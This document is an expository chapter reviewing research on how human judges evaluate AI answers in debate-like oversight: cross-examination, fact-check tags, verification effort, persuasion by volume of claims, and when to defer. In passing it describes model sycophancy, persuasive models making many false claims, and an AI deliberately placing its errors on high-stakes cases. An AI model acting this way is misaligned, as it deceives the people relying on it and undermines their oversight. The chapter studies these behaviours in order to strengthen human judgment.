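Courts rely on cross-examination by an informed opponent, which researchers have tested with mock jurors. *Reasoning About Scientific Evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999) reports on a simulated trial about a hostile work environment in which an expert described psychological research. Cross-examination about the quality of that research did little to help jurors tell sound from flawed evidence.

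Cross-examination worked better in Austin and Kovera's *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015). A control group shows what would have happened without whatever the researchers are testing, so a study that lacks one may prove very little. Mock jurors took this flaw into account more when the cross-examiner's questions explained it. The results may have been better than in the other study because the flaw was easier to explain, since jurors can see why a comparison matters without knowing the field. In both studies, the lawyer's knowledge could help only if the jurors understood the point of the questions.

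Cross-examination can also lead witnesses to abandon correct answers. In *"I Don't Think That's What Really Happened"* (2003), Zajac and Hayne interviewed young children about a visit to a police station and later challenged their answers as a defence lawyer would. Many children changed their answers, including correct ones. A juror who took those changes as signs of lying would have penalised truthful witnesses.

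### When questioning harms the honest side

Let *h* be the chance that an honest party appears to contradict itself under questioning, and *d* the chance that a dishonest one does. As in the earlier example of random checks, an apparent contradiction multiplies the odds of honesty by the likelihood ratio *h*/*d*, so it counts against a party only if *d* is larger than *h*. If *h* is 10% and *d* is 50%, a judge who thought a party 50% likely to be honest should lower that to 17% after an apparent contradiction. If both are 40%, the judge should stay at 50%. Rejecting every party that appears to contradict itself would then turn away 40% of honest parties and 40% of dishonest ones, which is no better than rejecting parties at random.

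Questioning therefore harms the honest side when honest answers change under pressure at least roughly as often as dishonest ones and the judge doesn't allow for this. A well-prepared liar can keep *d* low, and a language model that gives way too easily raises *h*. Rahman and colleagues list sycophancy, the tendency to adapt to a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, among the known faults of such models. A sycophantic model may withdraw a correct answer when a judge asks, "Are you sure?"

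A hostile questioner can also raise *h*. Suppose two honest copies of a debater agree on 90% of obscure yes-or-no questions. If the questioner asks ten independent questions of this kind, the copies have a 65% chance of disagreeing at least once. If the first disagreement ends the debate, a dishonest questioner would beat an honest debater about two times in three.

Designers can lower this risk by counting a contradiction only if it affects the answer in dispute, and by letting the questioned side explain it. They can also measure *h* directly by asking the same kinds of questions of arguers defending answers the experimenters know to be right.

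## Why a passed check can raise confidence too far

Twenty minutes of research made freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. An evaluator whose four tests all passed was certain that a program was correct, though it failed most of the other tests. Research and program tests have little in common, so the way people respond to checks in general probably explains part of this overconfidence. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied these responses with news headlines, search engines and mazes, in settings much simpler than an argument with an AI system.

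### Claims without a tag

Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of online stories. If a website puts warnings on the false stories they find, readers may assume that a story without a warning has passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that even a reader who follows Bayes' rule would believe unmarked stories more, because fact-checkers might have examined each one and found it true.

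In one study, 5,271 online workers rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the twelve false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a label that Facebook had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the false headlines had an average rating of 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. In the other group, the average was lower for false headlines with a warning, at 0.187, but higher for those without one, at 0.229. The increase was small, but across all unmarked headlines, true and false, it was about a third as large as the decrease for marked ones. Among the participants asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

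In a second experiment, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was more obvious this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture. Participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when none were stamped. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Trusting unstamped headlines more was reasonable on average, since 16 of the 20 were true, but it also made participants more willing to share the four that were false.

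A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. A missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline, and the effect disappeared. Participants' odds of sharing an unmarked headline were about 20% lower than in the group that saw no stamps.

The same reasoning applies to an argument in which only some claims have a tag. Suppose 70% of an arguer's claims are true, and a tool checks 40% of them at random and flags any that are false. A judge who knows this should be 80% confident in a claim without a flag, but one who assumes the tool checked everything will be certain of it. If the tool also marks the claims that pass, the judge can see which claims it didn't check and should stay 70% confident in those.

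The software that Khan and colleagues used marks both passed and failed checks, but only for quotations. The experiments with headlines don't show how judges treat the untagged words around a verified quotation. Headlines come from unrelated sources, whereas all the claims in an argument come from one arguer, so a judge who trusts a quotation may also trust the sentence that interprets it. Some workers in the study by Si and colleagues did something similar when they trusted explanations because those explanations quoted the evidence.

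### Search and the feeling of knowing

A judge who looks something up may also become too confident in their own knowledge. *Searching for Explanations* (2015), by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, reported nine experiments on this. Each had at least 302 participants, according to the University of Florida's *Google this* (2015). Participants who had searched the internet for explanations rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated topics than participants who had not searched.

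The difference remained when both groups spent the same time on the same content, and it appeared even when searches were unsuccessful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than did people who only read the same explanations.

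This could explain some of the confidence judges gain from research. A judge who has just looked up several legal terms may feel better able to apply a legal rule, even if none of the pages explained how. But the experiments measured how people rated their own ability, not whether they accepted a wrong answer. Someone who feels more knowledgeable might also be more willing to disagree with an AI system. The comparison with readers suggests that judges would gain less of this confidence if an assistant did the searching, but neither set of experiments tested AI assistants.

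### When a check seems worth the effort

Checking takes time, so judges have to decide whether it is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong verdict costs a judge $10, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a check would expose 80% of its wrong answers. The check is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $10, or $1.60. A judge who values their time at $12 an hour should be willing to spend up to eight minutes on it.

If the answer passes, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 5%. A second, independent check of the same quality is then worth only about 38 cents, or two minutes, so it makes sense to stop sooner. But if the first check actually exposes only 30% of wrong answers, the chance of error is still 15%, and a judge who overestimates the check will stop too early.

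In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted its route. Whenever its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

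In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. Following the route saved much more effort on these mazes because they take a long time to solve alone. Later studies replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which are harder to follow. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check.

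Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people often over-rely on AI because they choose to save effort, rather than because of an unavoidable bias. Many earlier studies had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, but checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists an estimate for each ingredient, a person checking the total still has to guess the calories in every ingredient.

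*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies and looks at whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation made the answer easier to verify, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

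Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, so the pattern is less convincing than a successful prediction would be. The five successes also include the early chatbot experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where some of the gains may not have come from verification.

Their account does explain why similar-looking evidence can differ so much in value. A sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles the question of where Albert Einstein was born. But when the question is whether a film review is favourable, an AI might highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, which the reader can only discover by reading all of it. Quotations about a character's motives are usually more like the film review example.

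A small change in the question can also make an explanation useless as a check. A highlighted route proves that a maze has a way out. But if the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a route to one of them proves little. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, a judge comparing two answers needs evidence about both.

When people can verify answers easily, even a poor AI system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who correctly identifies 80% of a set of images on their own. They then get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always recognise its right answers. The person accepts those and works on the rest alone, which raises their accuracy to 82%.

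### More claims than a judge can check

The effort needed to check an argument also depends on how many claims the arguer makes. Suppose an argument contains one false claim and the judge has time to check three claims at random. If there are 12 claims, the judge finds the false one 25% of the time. If there are 37, the chance is only 8%, and three passed checks leave 34 claims untested.

Those two totals come from a series of experiments on political persuasion. In the first large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked to language models that tried to change their minds about political issues. The most effective of eight instructions told the model to provide facts and evidence. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further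 shift of 0.30 percentage points towards the model's position.

When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation under most instructions, and 78% were rated accurate. When told to use information, it made over 25, and 62% were rated accurate. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one on average.

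The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. They found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. A developer who trains a model to persuade could therefore end up with a model that makes many more false claims, even without rewarding falsehood.

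A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

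Limiting the AI to the length and speed of a human debater removed its persuasive advantage and cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The limit also gave readers more time to think, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

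Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned a lot just as often when claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate.

These participants, who were not judges, received the same pay whatever they believed and rated their agreement with policies, which have no correct answer. Someone who agrees more with a policy after a conversation hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Judges whose pay depends on catching errors might read more critically, so the studies show what an arguer gains by saying more when nobody has a reason to check.

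Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive: each claim may persuade a little, a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data cannot separate these explanations. The last would especially harm a judge who can check only a few claims and might count the unchecked ones in the arguer's favour. A word limit, which most debate experiments already impose, guards against this but also leaves an honest arguer less room for evidence.

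### What the remedies cost

A remedy can lead judges to accept fewer wrong answers just by making them more suspicious of every answer. If judges choose between two answers and become equally suspicious of right and wrong ones, their overall accuracy rises only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they use the AI's advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first or wait for the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that these measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations alone. People liked and trusted these designs less, and the benefit was greatest for those who enjoy demanding thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the measures also made people accept fewer of the AI's right answers, so some of the improvement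 came from general suspicion of the AI.

Committing to an answer first also helps little if the judge has nothing to base it on. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the freelancers all gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still accepted most of its wrong answers. Committing early should help more if the judge can search or run a test beforehand.

Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In the fourth maze study, with 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned more money. But bonuses did not stop the fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues from over-relying on verdicts, or the freelancers from becoming more confident in wrong answers. The calculation of a check's value suggests a reason. Doubling the reward doubles that value, but it stays close to zero if the check would expose almost no wrong answers. Anyone who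 makes the effort can follow a route through a maze, but may still miss a misapplied rule of contract law.

Considering the opposite answer makes people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also somewhat less likely to accept right ones. The two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested had this effect, and by their figures the second explanation improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. People who saw both explanations were still more accurate than people with no help, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the explanations did more than make people suspicious. An AI model wrote the opposing case in that experiment. A judge who has to imagine it would need to know what evidence might exist, which the judge in the Pashkov consultancy did not know.

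Training with feedback teaches judges what a system's mistakes look like. Vasconcelos and colleagues told participants after every practice maze whether their answer was correct, because people in pilot studies had behaved erratically until they got used to the task. Many still accepted wrong suggestions after this training. Every participant received it, so the study doesn't show how much it helped. Among the fact-checkers, practice raised accuracy when they worked without help, but verdicts on the hardest sentences still misled them.

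Feedback has a further weakness when mistakes are rare. The experimenters made the AI err on two of the ten practice mazes. But if an AI system is wrong once in a hundred cases and a judge practises on fifty typical ones, the judge has a 60% chance of never seeing a mistake. The judge would then get positive feedback for accepting everything. Trainers can avoid this by deliberately adding wrong answers, as long as they know what realistic mistakes look like.

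### When it makes sense to defer

Accepting an answer without checking it can be sensible. Fok and Weld compare a person who is right 60% of the time with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is a sensible decision even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore propose judging reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, given what the person knew at the time.

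By that standard, many of the judges in these experiments relied too little on the AI. People who read GPT-3.5's explanations would have scored higher by accepting all of them, and so would most of the freelancers. A judge can sometimes do better still by learning when a system fails. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it makes mistakes.

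This reasoning assumes that past accuracy is a good guide to the present case, and it fails if something selects the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system advises on 1,000 decisions and is right on 990. A mistake causes a loss of 100 units on ten of the decisions and 1 unit on each of the others. The judge, working alone, is right 80% of the time. The table shows the expected loss if the AI's errors fall at random, and if they all fall on the ten high-stakes decisions because the AI or someone who controls it chose to put them there.

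| What the judge does | Cost if errors are random | Cost if errors are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the AI's answers | 20 | 1,000 |
| Decides everything alone | 398 | 398 |
| Decides only the ten costly cases alone | 210 | 200 |

The AI is 99% accurate in both columns. If its errors are random, accepting everything is by far the best policy. If the errors are chosen, accepting everything is the worst policy, and the judge should take over the ten high-stakes cases. When the judge is unsure whether the errors are random or chosen, taking over those cases gives a lower average loss if the probability that they are chosen is above about 19%.

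That threshold depends on how accurate the judge is. If the judge would be right on only half of the costly cases, the threshold rises to about 49%, so deferring can be the better choice even when the judge seriously doubts the AI. If a verification tool raises the judge's accuracy on those cases to 95%, the threshold drops to about 4%.
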